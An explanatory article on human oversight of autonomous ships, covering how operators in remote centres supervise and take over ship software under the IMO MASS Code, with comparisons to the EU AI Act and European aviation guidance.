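# Human oversight of autonomous ships and other safety-critical autonomous systems

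## How people and autonomous systems divide the work

Human oversight of autonomous systems means keeping a person able to watch the system and take control of it. Regulators usually require such a person as a condition of approving autonomous ships, vehicles and aircraft. How much this person improves safety depends on what they can see, how much time, authority and skill they have, and what else they are doing when they need to step in.

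An *autonomous system* is a machine that, under specified conditions, decides on and carries out actions without human intervention. The *operator* is the person who supervises it and may have to control it, on board or from a distance. Autonomy goes further than automation. *What factors may influence decision-making* (Lynch, Banks and colleagues, 2022), a review of research on people who operate uncrewed vehicles, adopts definitions of automation as a machine doing a job that a person used to do and autonomy as a system's ability to make its own decisions about its actions. By these definitions, an autopilot that holds a heading is automation, while software that detects another ship and chooses a course around it has some autonomy.

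The usual term for an autonomous ship is *maritime autonomous surface ship* (MASS), meaning a ship that can to some degree operate independently of human interaction. The definition comes from the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, a non-mandatory code for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the code in May 2026. A ship with extra automation counts as a MASS only if the technology augments or replaces work that the crew on board would otherwise do in running the ship.

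### One watch in a remote operations centre

The following watch is imaginary, but its alarm screen follows a sketch in Porathe's *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships* (2023).

A cargo ship with nobody on board is crossing open water at 12 knots. Its operator sits in a *remote operations centre*, a place off the ship from which people can operate some or all of its functions, and also watches three other ships. Early plans envisaged a heavier load. MUNIN, a European research project that ran from 2013 to 2015, envisaged one operator for six ships on the open ocean, fewer in complex waters and probably one during mooring. The *master*, the one person responsible for the ship's safe operation at a given time, works in the same centre and has approved the voyage plan. The operator's job is *supervisory control*, which means setting goals, watching a machine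 carry them out, and intervening when needed.

For now there is little to do, because the ship is inside its *operational envelope*, the stated capabilities and limits within which the whole ship may operate, including limits on waters, weather, traffic and the quality of the radio link. Each system on board also has its own *operational design domain*, the range of conditions in which that system or function works as intended. When fog is too thick for the cameras, they are outside their design domain, but the ship may still be inside its envelope if radar can replace them.

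Then a small coastal freighter appears six nautical miles away on the port bow, also making 12 knots, on a course at right angles to the ship's. They are closing at about 17 knots (the square root of 12² + 12²), so if neither changes course or speed they will collide in about 21 minutes. Suppose avoiding action has to begin while they are still a mile and a half apart, a little over five minutes before the collision. The *time budget*, the time between the first sign of a problem and the last moment when action can still prevent harm, is then about 16 minutes. The operator may get much less. Here the system raises its alarm when the ships are three miles apart, which leaves the operator about five minutes.

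A chime sounds and a warning opens on the operator's screen. Its orange border means the operator does not need to take manual action. An icon shows a freighter on the port bow that should give way. Under the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs), when two powered ships cross, the one with the other on its starboard side must keep clear. A line of text gives the software's analysis that Rule 17 applies and the autonomous ship should keep its course and speed. A countdown shows the time left before the autonomous ship makes a full turn to starboard to avoid the freighter.

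The operator has been busy with another ship and first has to rebuild *situational awareness*, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and projecting what comes next. How quickly the operator can do this depends partly on the system's *transparency*, meaning how far it shows what it detects, what it plans to do, why, and with what level of confidence. Porathe's sketch covers most of this, with weather, a picture of the situation, the software's reasoning and alternative manoeuvres that the operator can select with a click. It doesn't show the software's level of confidence, although the operator has to judge how far to believe the software. The aim is *calibrated reliance*, which means depending on the system when it is likely to be right and questioning it when it is not.

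The freighter's officer then radios the ship, which relays the call ashore. The freighter's steering has failed and it cannot turn. The operator decides not to wait for the countdown and *overrides* the navigation system, which means taking control of a function running autonomously or remotely. The operator has no wheel and instead orders a lower speed. The software carries out the order, and the freighter crosses safely ahead. Porathe thinks goal-based commands like this are safer than fully manual control. He doubts that remote operators who have long since lost their ship-handling skills could control a ship manually. Once the freighter is clear, the operator gives control back to the navigation system and returns to the other three ships.

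This was a *takeover*, a transfer of control that starts when the operator notices a problem and steps in without being prompted. The software had a plan and had not requested help. If it had found no solution and prompted the operator to act, the transfer would have been a *handover*. The difference matters for design because a handover depends on the software, rather than the operator, detecting the problem.

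If the ship can no longer stay within its envelope, it enters a *fallback state*, a condition its designers defined in advance, such as holding position or lying at anchor.

Researchers use the term *human-autonomy teaming* for arrangements in which people and an autonomous system depend on each other to do a shared task, though some of them object to the word "team".

### Four kinds of work

It is tempting to ask how autonomous the ship in this watch is, as if the answer were a single number. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offered a better question. They divided the work that a machine might take over into four kinds:

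- gathering information
- analysing it
- deciding what to do
- carrying out the decision

Designers can automate each of the four kinds of work separately, and to a low or a high degree. The paper aimed to give them an objective basis for choosing which functions to automate and how far, on the ground that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. A quarter of a century later, IMO's Code used the same four kinds of work to define a "control action".

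The model makes it easy to see what shifted during the watch, and how both arrangements differ from an ordinary bridge.

| Kind of work | Conventional bridge | Example ship, sailing itself | Example ship, after the override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Radar, position signals and the officer's own eyes and ears | Radar, cameras and position signals | The same sensors, plus the radio call that the operator hears |
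| Analysing it | Radar computes how close the ships will pass; the officer judges what the other ship will do | Software does both | Software computes the distances; the operator judges the other ship |
| Deciding | The officer | Software, unless the operator objects | The operator |
| Carrying it out | Autopilot holds the course that the officer sets | Software commands rudder and engine | Software brings the ship to the speed that the operator sets |

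As the table shows, parts of a conventional ship are already heavily automated. Porathe divides navigation into avoiding grounding and avoiding other ships. Electronic charts, satellite positioning and an autopilot already do the first well, and many ships follow their routes without manual steering when the sea around them is empty. Crews still avoid other ships manually. An autonomous ship therefore adds the most automation in the middle two rows, analysis and decision, which are also the hardest for an operator to check. The operator can easily see that a ship is turning, but to judge whether it should turn, they have to redo at least some of the analysis within the time budget.

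Two ships with similar amounts of automation can also require quite different work from their operators. If software gathers and analyses the information and a person makes the decisions, that person relies on the software's picture of the situation. If a person analyses the information and decides, and the software only carries out the decisions, the operator stays busy but knows the situation well.

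### From direct control to no supervision

The row for decisions shows how much control the operator has. Under direct control, the operator chooses each course and speed, whether by using a joystick or typing in a heading. A more automated system proposes a manoeuvre and waits for the operator to approve it. Under supervisory control, the system acts on its own, but the operator can stop it or change what it does. With no supervision, the system acts and nobody can intervene. The best-known of the finer scales, which Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published in 1978, has ten levels. At the seventh, the computer acts and then informs the human, and at the tenth it ignores the human.

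Approving and supervising can look alike on a screen, but they lead to different actions when the operator does not answer. A ship that needs approval carries on as before, which may be the worst thing to do with another vessel ahead, while a supervised ship makes its planned manoeuvre, right or wrong. The countdown in the example watch is a form of supervision, because the ship goes ahead unless the operator objects. If the radio link drops, a supervised ship becomes unsupervised without anyone having chosen it.

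Much of the literature describes these arrangements by the operator's relation to a control "loop", but the terms are used inconsistently. For Lynch and colleagues, a human *in the loop* gives commands and makes decisions while the system carries out automated tasks, and a human *on the loop* monitors a system that is running by itself. Porathe uses "in the loop" for any design that gives the operator a chance to override, which includes some designs that Lynch and colleagues would call on the loop. "Out of the loop" can describe either a design that acts without consulting anyone or an operator who has lost track of events and needs time to catch up, which can happen even when the design puts the operator in the loop.

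Porathe prefers to keep people in the loop but accepts that the ship must be able to act alone when the operator is unavailable or cut off. The software therefore has to change its level of autonomy during a voyage, which he calls "a tricky issue".

### Degrees of autonomy and modes of operation

IMO's first attempt to sort autonomous ships used a single scale. For a scoping exercise that it completed in 2021, on how existing treaties would apply to such ships, it defined four degrees of autonomy:

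1. A ship with automated processes and decision support. Seafarers on board operate it; some functions run automatically and at times unsupervised, with seafarers ready to take control.
2. A remotely controlled ship with seafarers on board. People elsewhere operate it, and those on board can take over.
3. A remotely controlled ship without seafarers on board.
4. A fully autonomous ship, whose operating system makes decisions and determines actions by itself.

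Research papers still commonly use these degrees, but each degree combines two questions, where the people are and who decides. The ship in the example watch had no crew and steered itself, which suggests degree four, but an operator ashore was watching and at one point set its speed, which suggests degree three. Lynch and colleagues put uncrewed ships that work with a remote centre in degree three, but note that an operator might run such a ship anywhere between direct and autonomous control. The degree can also change during a voyage. Song, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Safety and efficiency of human-MASS interactions*, give the example of a ship that crosses the open sea with minimal human intervention and then needs a great deal of human oversight in the traffic of a port approach.

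The definitions in IMO's 2026 Code use *modes of operation* instead of degrees. A mode specifies whether the ship's functions run autonomously or under remote operation, and whether people are on board. Its description must also identify which functions it covers, which human or software "agent" performs each one, who supervises, and where those agents are. A ship can therefore use one mode for voyage planning and another for collision avoidance. This is closer to the four-part model than to the old scale, and it requires the designer to write down the operator's share of the work function by function.

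### How ships differ from cars and aircraft

Much of what researchers know about supervising autonomous machines comes from aviation and road transport, and not all of it applies to ships. The most obvious difference is speed. Lynch and colleagues point out that aircraft travel much faster than ships and move in three dimensions, so operators of uncrewed aircraft have less time to decide. A remote ship operator often has minutes. But a large ship responds slowly to its rudder and engine, so the operator has to decide well before the danger arrives, and a stopped ship drifts, unlike a car waiting at the roadside.

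The quiet periods are also longer. On an ocean passage, a watch may involve nothing but monitoring, which people do badly. The operator ashore has also lost what mariners call ship sense, the feel of the vessel's motion and the view from its windows, and has to work out the situation from screens when an alarm sounds. Porathe asks whether an operator should have "six seconds or six minutes" to respond. He answers that no single figure fits, because an officer who has followed a situation from the bridge may need only seconds, while someone who has been attending to another ship is more likely to need minutes.

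The collision rules add a difficulty that programmers of aircraft autopilots mostly do not face. The COLREGs require action that is "early and substantial" and taken "in ample time", with regard to "good seamanship", without attaching numbers to these phrases. How much time is ample depends on the weather, the traffic and the distance to land. Two navigators also have to choose compatible manoeuvres, though they may never speak, and Porathe cites an older description of collision avoidance as a game of coordination. If software computes that a close pass is safe and efficient, the officer on the other ship may still see it as a provocation and respond in a way the software did not predict.

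Finally, the link between ship and shore can fail. Porathe takes it as certain that this will happen and that some requests for help will go unanswered, so the ship will have to find a solution by itself. In mid-ocean, there may be nobody within a day's sailing who could board the ship and fix the fault.

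## What maritime rules ask of the operator

Rules for conventional ships assume that people are on board to keep a lookout, steer, fight fires and answer the radio. These rules include the main treaty on ship safety, the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS). IMO's Code for autonomous ships supplements SOLAS for ships on which software or people ashore do some of this work. IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the Code as resolution MSC.595(111), and it took effect on 1 July 2026. Under the Code, an autonomous ship should offer the same level of safety as a conventional one.

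### Scope and legal force

The Code covers cargo ships under chapter I of SOLAS and the remote operations centres that run them. It does not cover passenger ships, and paragraph 2.1 also excludes high-speed cargo craft, warships and government ships on non-commercial service. The Code applies to a cargo ship only when the *Administration* (the government of the ship's flag state) judges that compliance with other rules is impracticable or insufficient. It then applies to individual functions, even if a crew on board handles all the others. The resolution also invites governments to apply the Code, as far as practicable, to ships under 500 gross tonnage.

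Almost every provision of the Code uses "should" where a treaty would use "shall". Paragraph 1.2.4 makes the Code non-mandatory, though it was drafted with a later binding version in mind. An owner does not breach an international obligation just by ignoring it. But the ship still has to comply with SOLAS and the collision rules, and a ship without a crew cannot comply literally with provisions written for people on board. Its owner needs the flag state to accept some other arrangement, and the Code gives the two of them a procedure for agreeing on one.

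The procedure starts with a *concept of operations*, a document that describes the ship, its operational envelope, and how people and software divide the work. The applicant also submits a test plan and a risk assessment, for which the Code cites several methods. If the flag state is satisfied, the ship receives a safety certificate. The remote operations centre needs its own certificate for each ship it operates.

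Part II of the Code contains the main provisions on oversight, and its principles apply to every ship that goes through this process. Part III sets goals for particular functions, such as navigation and fire protection, and the flag state can agree to waive chapters that do not fit the ship.

### Understanding, supervising and being ready

Paragraph 8.7.1 contains the basic list. Everyone responsible for managing the ship's operations, on board or ashore, should be able to:

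- understand and interpret the system's outputs
- supervise the system and verify the decisions it initiates, "as appropriate"
- intervene or override it, "if required"

In the example watch, the operator would verify a decision by checking that Rule 17 applied before the software acted on it. Verification is the most demanding item on the list because it requires the underlying information and enough time to work through it. An operator who sees only the software's conclusion can accept or reject it but can't verify it. Because the requirement is qualified by "as appropriate", the designer and the flag state decide which decisions the operator has to check.

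The Code is stricter about voyage plans. Under paragraph 16.4.1, a navigation system should not be able to use or change a voyage plan until the master has checked and approved the plan or the change. Paragraph 16.4.3, on avoiding collisions and groundings, has no such approval step. A ship can therefore need approval for its route but only supervision for a turn to avoid another vessel.

Paragraph 8.7.2 calls for more than the ability to intervene. It states that operating a ship without any human interaction "has limitations", so crew and remote operators should "always be able and prepared to take over" from autonomous functions "without risk to the outcome of the task".

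Taken literally, paragraph 8.7.2 sets a very high standard. "Always" makes no exception for an operator who is busy with another ship, and few transfers of control are free of risk. The paragraph is also hard to reconcile with other parts of the Code. Chapter 17 allows for the loss of the radio link, when nobody ashore can take over and the ship may have to enter a fallback state. Paragraph 10.7 has the milder aim of a takeover that "minimizes risk". Flag states will probably have to treat 8.7.2 as a principle for dividing the work, under which no autonomous function should depend on a backup skill that the people responsible for it do not have. If Porathe is right that remote operators will lose their ship-handling skills, a design that relies on them to steer manually in an emergency does not meet even this reading.

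Under paragraph 8.7.4, the crew or remote operator should have "ample time and sufficient information" to establish situational awareness, assume responsibility and exercise control. Neither the Code nor the collision rules specify how long ample time is, but under the collision rules an officer on the bridge judges it for each situation. On an autonomous ship, a designer may have to make much of that judgement in advance by choosing the distance at which an alarm sounds. In the example watch, an alarm at three miles left the operator about five minutes of a possible 16, and the Code does not determine whether that was enough.

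As Porathe points out, no single takeover time fits every situation, so there is good reason to leave a general figure out of the Code. But the Code could have required each applicant to state and demonstrate a figure for their own ship. Its model for the concept of operations suggests limits on wind, visibility, water depth and even the number of ships within six nautical miles, yet does not mention how long an operator needs to take over.

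### What the software has to provide

Operators can only do these things if the software allows it, so paragraph 10.7, on "controllability", sets requirements for the software. The software should give operators accurate, timely, sufficient and unambiguous information, and let them check at any time how accurate its output is and how well it is performing. Operators should be able to take control, or adjust what the system is doing, quickly enough to keep risk and disruption low. They should get clear feedback on their commands, with confirmation where necessary.

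Paragraph 10.4 adds that software should be transparent and explainable for all its decision-making processes. Gustavo Leite Neves da Luz, a scholar of the law of the sea, suggests in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control* (2026) that an explanation is good enough if it lets the operator judge whether the output is reliable within the system's operational design domain. This is more practical than requiring that the operator be able to follow every calculation, a standard few systems could meet. The alarm screen in the example watch would have trouble passing even da Luz's test, because it showed the software's reasoning but not its confidence level.

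Problems of this kind should be found before the ship enters service. Under paragraph 9.12.2, remote operators should take an active part in validating the systems in realistic scenarios before certification.

Chapter 13 covers alerts, which largely determine how a handover begins. It builds on IMO's existing standards for alerts on conventional bridges. If practicable, one situation should produce no more than one alert, and the system should keep the total number of alerts low, especially high-priority ones. Each alert should help the operator understand the consequences and decide what to do. An audible alert should lead the operator to the workstation where they can deal with the problem. The master should receive alerts at all times.

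Paragraph 13.4.1 lists examples of alerts that an autonomous ship needs in addition to the usual ones:

- The ship is entering a fallback state, or needs to.
- The ship has left its operational envelope and cannot reach a fallback state.
- Equipment has failed in a way that affects the ship's functions or removes a backup.
- A critical system has left its operational design domain, or is about to.
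- Something has gone wrong in the remote operations centre itself, such as a power or communications failure.

An alert that a system is *about to* leave its design domain is especially useful because it gives the operator time to prepare, though the Code does not specify how much. These alerts also depend on the ship's systems recognising their own limits, which paragraph 8.3.2.2 calls for. In the example watch, the critical information was a radio message that the other ship's steering had failed. None of the listed alerts would have reported this. Operators have to notice such things for themselves, and the Code has much less on how to keep them alert enough to do it. Paragraph 14.3 has a single line on this, which states that watchkeeping duties should be designed to maintain "operational attentiveness".

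### Taking control, passing it on and recording it

Under paragraph 16.5, an operator should be able to override the navigation system from any place that can control navigation. The override should be simple to use and independent of the systems it controls, and it should let the operator take control immediately.

In the example watch, the operator's order to slow down went through the navigation software. That works when the software is sound and has only misjudged another ship, but if the software itself has failed, the order may have no effect. A ship that uses the goal-based commands Porathe prefers would therefore still need an independent route to the engine and rudder. Paragraph 16.3.2 contains a related requirement that the ship be able to operate safely by other means if its navigation system fails.

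The word "immediately" can apply only to the control itself, not to its effects. An operator who has just pressed the button may not yet know what orders to give.

Control also passes between people, for example when a watch ends or when one centre takes over from another. The main danger is that both people think they have control, or that neither does. Under paragraph 18.2.5, all necessary information should pass to the new location and match at both ends. Only one location should have control at a time, and displays in the centre and on the ship should show clearly which one. The ship should never be without control during the transfer, and a safe transfer should remain possible during a failure or an emergency.

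Under Chapter 14, a master or watchkeeper who takes over should also have enough time beforehand to establish situational awareness and become fully familiar with the ship and the centre. This condition is hard to meet when control is transferred in an emergency. If a centre loses power, the staff of a backup centre can hardly spend half an hour getting to know the ship, so they would need to have been following it already.

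Investigators need to be able to reconstruct who or what was in control. Under paragraph 9.10, systems should log enough detail to restore a complete record of the ship's operations, including remote operation and automated decisions. The owner should keep the data for at least 30 days and give it to the flag state and accident investigators on request. The requirements for voyage data recorders, the "black boxes" of conventional ships, also apply. According to da Luz, such records are meant to show both what happened and whether intervention was realistically possible. That would require a record of what the operator's screen showed and when, which the Code's wording seems to cover but does not specifically mention.

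### Who is in command

Every autonomous ship, whatever its mode of operation, should have a human master with the means to intervene (details in paragraph 14.2.1). The master is responsible for the ship's safe operation at all times and may work on board or in a remote operations centre. Several masters can take turns during one voyage, but only one should be responsible at any time. If any crew or other people are on board, the master should be on board too.

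This last provision protects people who would otherwise be at sea without anyone in command on board. It covers harbour pilots, maintenance technicians and survivors whom the ship has picked up, since all of them are persons on board. Yet chapter 21, on search and rescue, calls for arrangements that let survivors on board communicate with a remote operations centre, which would be most useful if the master were still ashore. The Code does not explain how the two provisions fit together.

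The master's authority may also extend across more than one organisation. Under paragraph 11.3, a company that does not run the ship can operate the centre, with its own safety management system that supplements the ship's. The master retains overriding authority under paragraph 11.2.3, and paragraph 14.2.1 calls for clear lines of authority between people on board and ashore. How far a master can delegate tasks to remote operators remains open. According to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*, the committee agreed that separate provisions on delegation were unnecessary at this stage.

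### One centre, several ships

The Code does not limit how many ships one operator may supervise or one master may command. The rule of "one master per ship" still allows the same person to be master of any number of ships.

Several of its provisions do affect the number indirectly. Each ship that a centre operates needs its own minimum safe manning document, a certificate that lists the people required to run the ship safely. Under paragraph 5.9.4, a centre with several ships also needs a master plan for watchkeeping and other tasks, and every flag state that issued one of the manning documents has to approve it. Under paragraph 6.4.2, if a centre approved for one ship wants to add a second, the flag state may have to review the assumptions behind the first approval.

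Under paragraph 13.4.2, a workstation that shows alerts for several ships should sort them by ship and let the operator pass one ship's alerts to a colleague. An abnormal situation that affects more than one ship should count as an alarm, a high-priority class of alert. When an emergency alarm sounds, paragraph 13.4.3 requires that dedicated operators, including the master, be able to take control of the ship until the emergency is over. This affects staffing, because the operator in the example watch had three other ships, and someone would have to look after those during a long emergency.

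A numerical limit could appear in the approval documents. One of them, the task allocation summary, should make it possible to evaluate the operators' workload and support. The record attached to a centre's certificate has space for operational limitations, and the examples given include the human element and the number of control stations. A flag state could therefore write "no more than three ships per operator" into the record. Another flag state might accept six for a similar centre, and both would be following the Code.

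### How remote operators qualify

Seafarers train and qualify under the 1978 International Convention on Standards of Training, Certification and Watchkeeping for Seafarers (STCW). People have disputed for years whether it applies to someone who runs a ship from an office. MarineLink's *IMO Agrees on Relevance of STCW to Autonomous Shipping* (2023) reports that in June 2023 the Maritime Safety Committee took the position that STCW covers seafarers on board an autonomous ship but not masters and operators ashore, so the Code for autonomous ships would have to address the training of those ashore.

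The result is a compromise. Under paragraphs 14.2.2 and 14.4.2, remote operators should be qualified to at least the level STCW requires and have additional assessed training in remote operations. They also need to familiarise themselves with each ship assigned to them and take part in drills. But paragraph 14.1.2 only provides that a flag state "may" consider STCW's training and watchkeeping standards for jobs in the centre. Under 14.1.3, it may also treat the centre as a place directly associated with the ship's bridge or engine room, so that STCW's watchkeeping rules can apply to the people there. According to IMO's report on the session, one delegation objected that there was too little experience with remote centres to decide this, but the committee kept the provision.

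In practice, STCW sets the level of qualification, while each flag state decides how far the convention's own rules apply ashore. The Code also allows a flag state to accept time spent in remote operations as equivalent to sea service when an operator renews a certificate. This makes a career ashore easier to sustain, but some operators could renew their certificates after years without handling a ship at sea, even though they must always be ready to take over.

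The committee plans to fill in the details in three steps: the general provisions now in the Code, then guidance during a trial period, and finally mandatory standards in a suitable treaty or code.

Some countries have started developing their own standards. The UK's Maritime and Coastguard Agency (MCA) is piloting a national scheme, which its *Remote Operator Training and Certification Pilot Framework* describes as an initial benchmark for training providers. The agency's existing guidance, the notice MGN 703, still applies during the pilot. The tables in the MCA's *Remote Operator Training and Certification Framework* list what an operator should know or be able to do, and how an assessor can check this. Several entries for operators below management level closely match the Code's provisions on oversight.

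| Subject | What the assessor looks for |
|---|---|
| Duty to intervene in autonomous functions | The operator explains what the system can and cannot do, and recognises when intervention is necessary |
| Reliability of information reaching the centre | The operator questions information before acting, and recognises when it is not good enough to act on |
| Limits of situational awareness ashore | The operator understands how their own awareness may be impaired |
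| Poor or lost connection | The operator recognises the problem, knows its effect on the ship, and follows the right procedure |
| Giving and taking control | The operator follows the procedure, and the ship's systems remain under control throughout |

The tables are more concrete than the Code. For example, an operator should stop work if the ship needs more bandwidth than is safely available. For each entry, however, the assessor can rely on evidence from one or more of the following: an approved training programme, simulator training, practical training or an examination. A candidate could therefore satisfy the entry on intervention by explaining it well in an examination, without ever having taken over from a failing system. None of the entries in the table above has a time limit or specifies how many ships the operator should be watching.

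### What seafarers' bodies and governments wanted

The provisions on people were among the last parts of the Code to be settled. By mid-2025 the committee had finalised 18 chapters, leaving mainly the one on the "human element", according to MarineLink.

The Council of the EU's *Proposed Amendments to chapter 15 (Human Element) of the MASS Code* (2025) contains a draft submission from that period. Its listed sponsors were Germany, the Netherlands, Spain, the UK, the International Federation of Shipmasters' Associations, the International Transport Workers' Federation and the Nautical Institute, a professional body for mariners. They proposed narrowing the chapter to manning and training because other chapters by then covered topics such as display design. The adopted chapter 14 has this narrower focus and much of their wording, but it leaves out some of what they asked for.

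| Draft of March 2025 | Code as adopted in May 2026 |
|---|---|
| The master is always responsible, and is on board if anyone else is | Adopted |
| Several masters may serve on one voyage if the flag state approves the manning levels | Adopted without the express condition |
| Remote operators who keep watch qualify under STCW as if they were serving at sea | All remote operators qualify to at least the level STCW requires; the comparison with service at sea is gone |
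| A new master or watchkeeper has time to become familiar with the ship and centre | Adopted, with time to establish situational awareness added |
| Too many systems and interfaces should not overburden remote operators | No direct equivalent in chapter 14; the approval documents should allow the flag state to evaluate workload |
| Manning levels take account of a weak or lost connection | Manning levels take account of technology, degraded operation, fallback states and emergencies |
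| The company issues a crew list that includes remote operators | No equivalent |

The change concerning overburdened operators matters most for oversight. The sponsors' version was a principle for deciding how many people a ship needs. Under the adopted Code, the flag state should be able to evaluate workload from the documents. The Code specifies no consequence if the workload is too high, although the general principles on fatigue and sufficient staffing still apply.

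The sponsors also considered whether one master could be responsible for several ships. An earlier joint working group had supported the idea in principle but had not worked out the conditions. The sponsors wanted the Code to keep existing manning principles for now and leave the question to the trial period. The adopted text is consistent with that position, since it contains no conditions for such an arrangement.

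Also at the May 2026 session, the Cook Islands told the committee that the Code gave too little consideration to the human element, and asked how IMO would secure a fair transition to other work for seafarers, particularly those from developing countries. Saudi Arabia had proposed including human-automation interaction in the Code. According to IMO's report, the committee decided that the trial period would be a better time to consider it. The omission is significant because human-automation interaction covers much of what determines whether a person can supervise a machine.

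### Responsibility without the capacity to act

The Code always names a master, which at the operational level avoids the common worry that nobody will be responsible when an autonomous machine causes harm. It does not settle who is liable in law. Da Luz sees a more precise danger in a "capability gap", where the master has the responsibility but lacks the information, time, authority or means of intervention to fulfil it.

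Article 94 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea already requires a flag state to exercise effective jurisdiction and control over its ships, which includes ensuring that each ship is in the charge of a properly qualified master and officers. Da Luz argues that the convention does not require a master to command from the bridge, so a master may lawfully work ashore. But this arrangement must still provide effective control, and a master without the means to act would not provide it.

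Article 98 obliges states to require their ships' masters to help people in danger at sea and, where this can reasonably be expected, to go as fast as possible to the rescue of people in distress. A master ashore can turn a ship without a crew towards a life raft, but can get exhausted people out of the water only if the designers have provided a way to do it.

Under Chapter 21 of the Code, each ship should have a rescue plan, equipment that works safely without a crew, and somewhere safe for survivors to stay. The Code leaves the method of recovery largely to that plan.

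Many of the provisions described above address parts of da Luz's objection. Paragraphs 8.7.4 and 10.7 deal with information and time, and 16.5 provides a way to intervene. The rules on lines of authority and logs help make the master's role workable and open to later scrutiny. Da Luz accepts that the Code "begins to define" the necessary conditions.

The main weakness is in how an applicant proves that these conditions exist. The Code's guidance on test plans covers high-risk functions, unexpected inputs, system faults and fallback states, but it does not list a test of whether an operator who has been watching something else can understand a problem and take over in time. The requirement to involve remote operators in validation comes closest. A strict flag state could use it to demand such a test, though a lenient one could accept much less.

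When an uncrewed ship loses its radio link, its master is still responsible under paragraph 14.2.1 but can do nothing until the link returns. Defenders of the Code could reply that masters have never been able to act at every moment, since the master of a conventional ship remains responsible while asleep. That is a fair point, and it suggests that the master's capability should be judged by the whole arrangement around them. On a conventional ship, that arrangement includes an officer on watch who can respond to something nobody planned for. An uncrewed ship without its link has only its software and the fallback states that its designers chose in advance, so those choices have to be good enough to make up for the master's absence.

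### The road to a binding code

IMO (2026) expects to start developing a mandatory version of the Code in 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032 through a new chapter of SOLAS. Several delegations think this timetable is unrealistic and have suggested 2036 instead. The committee's working group conceded that 2032 was ambitious but kept the 2030 adoption target, which it may revisit.

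Until then, governments and companies are supposed to learn from using the voluntary Code, in what the committee calls an *experience-building phase*. The committee agreed in May 2026 to establish this phase, but its working group ran out of time to discuss how the phase should work.

That task fell to the committee's 112th session. IMO's letter inviting governments to the meeting, *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026), gives the dates as 14 to 18 December 2026, so as of early December the committee had not decided anything about the framework. The draft instructions for its working group include a reporting template, specifications for a data repository, and requests to the specialist sub-committees that will review the Code.

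Governments and industry have already submitted competing ideas. Japan proposed a standard feedback form with three categories of feedback, and South Korea proposed a three-stage process modelled on the one IMO used for its ballast water rules. One Sea, an industry association, wants standardised data and strict deadlines. Some delegations warned against overly burdensome reporting, and others asked for a process that developing countries could manage with limited technical staff.

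How much the phase can reveal about oversight will depend on what the template covers. If companies report only voyages and casualties, a long run of uneventful trips could look like proof that remote masters are in effective control, even if none of them had needed to intervene. Da Luz wants the phase to include transfers of command between centres, weak connections, simultaneous alerts from several ships, software updates that change who does what, and attempts to override a system under time pressure. He also suggests collecting near misses and failed interventions, because they show when a master can no longer use their authority.

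## What rules ask in aviation, road transport, nuclear power and defence

IMO's Code requires every autonomous ship to have a master and lists what operators should be able to do, but it gives no figure for how quickly they must act or how many ships they may watch. Regulators of aircraft, cars, reactors and weapons also have to decide who is responsible, what that person must be able to do, how quickly, and for how many machines. Their rules differ widely on responsibility and required abilities, but most are as vague as IMO's on response time and the number of machines.

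Much of this law was also unfinished in early December 2026. The US rule on drones flown beyond the operator's sight was still a proposal, Britain had not yet set up its licensing scheme for operators of driverless vehicles, and the EU's requirements for human oversight of high-risk AI did not yet apply.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has the most detailed general description of an overseer's job. It concerns *high-risk* AI systems, a legal category that includes safety components of regulated products and AI for certain listed purposes, such as hiring, policing and running water or power supplies. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is "appropriate and proportionate", the overseers must be able to:

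- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

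Most of this resembles the basic list in IMO's Code, but the item on automation bias has no counterpart there. The item is useful but weak, because overseers only have to be able to "remain aware" of the tendency. A person who knows about automation bias can still accept a wrong answer from a system that has been right for months. A developer could arguably comply by providing a paragraph in the manual and an hour of training. A stronger provision would require the developer to show that overseers catch a minimum share of the system's errors.

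The Act divides responsibility between two organisations and gives nobody a role like a ship's master. The *provider*, which develops the system or puts it on the market, must build in oversight measures or specify ones for the user to adopt. Article 26 requires the *deployer*, which uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Article 14 sets no time limit and no cap on the number of systems one person may oversee. Its only numerical requirement applies to systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two qualified people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

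Under the original timetable, these requirements would have applied to most of the listed uses from 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products a year later. Amendments in 2026, part of the Digital Omnibus package, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

### How far the Act reaches transport equipment

Neither date matters much for most transport equipment, because Article 14 does not apply to it directly. Article 2(2) sets apart products that already have their own EU approval systems, including cars, trains, marine equipment and civil aircraft. The Act instead amends each sector's legislation so that the European Commission must take the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, into account when it writes detailed rules on AI safety components. Article 105 makes this change for marine equipment, Articles 107 and 109 for motor vehicles, and Article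 108 for aviation.

A collision-avoidance system on an EU-flagged ship would therefore have to meet Article 14 only in the form that the rules on marine equipment eventually give it. The EU's Marine Equipment Directive covers equipment on board ships, so it is unclear which rules, if any, would apply Article 14 to software in a remote operations centre ashore. By contrast, AI safety components that manage road traffic are on the Act's own list of high-risk uses and have to comply directly.

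Transport needs its own rules because pressing a stop button does not make every vehicle safe. Software that ranks job applicants can halt safely at any moment, but a stopped ship drifts and an airliner cannot stop in the air. A "safe state" therefore has to mean something different for each kind of vehicle.

### Levels of AI in European aviation

Aviation has gone furthest in translating the Act into its own terms. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI into three levels in its concept papers, which are non-binding guidance. Level 1 AI assists a person who makes the decisions. At Level 2, which EASA calls "human-AI teaming", systems can take decisions automatically under human oversight. Level 3 is "advanced automation". The proposed third issue of the guidance describes operations in which the human user may be present only remotely, or not at all.

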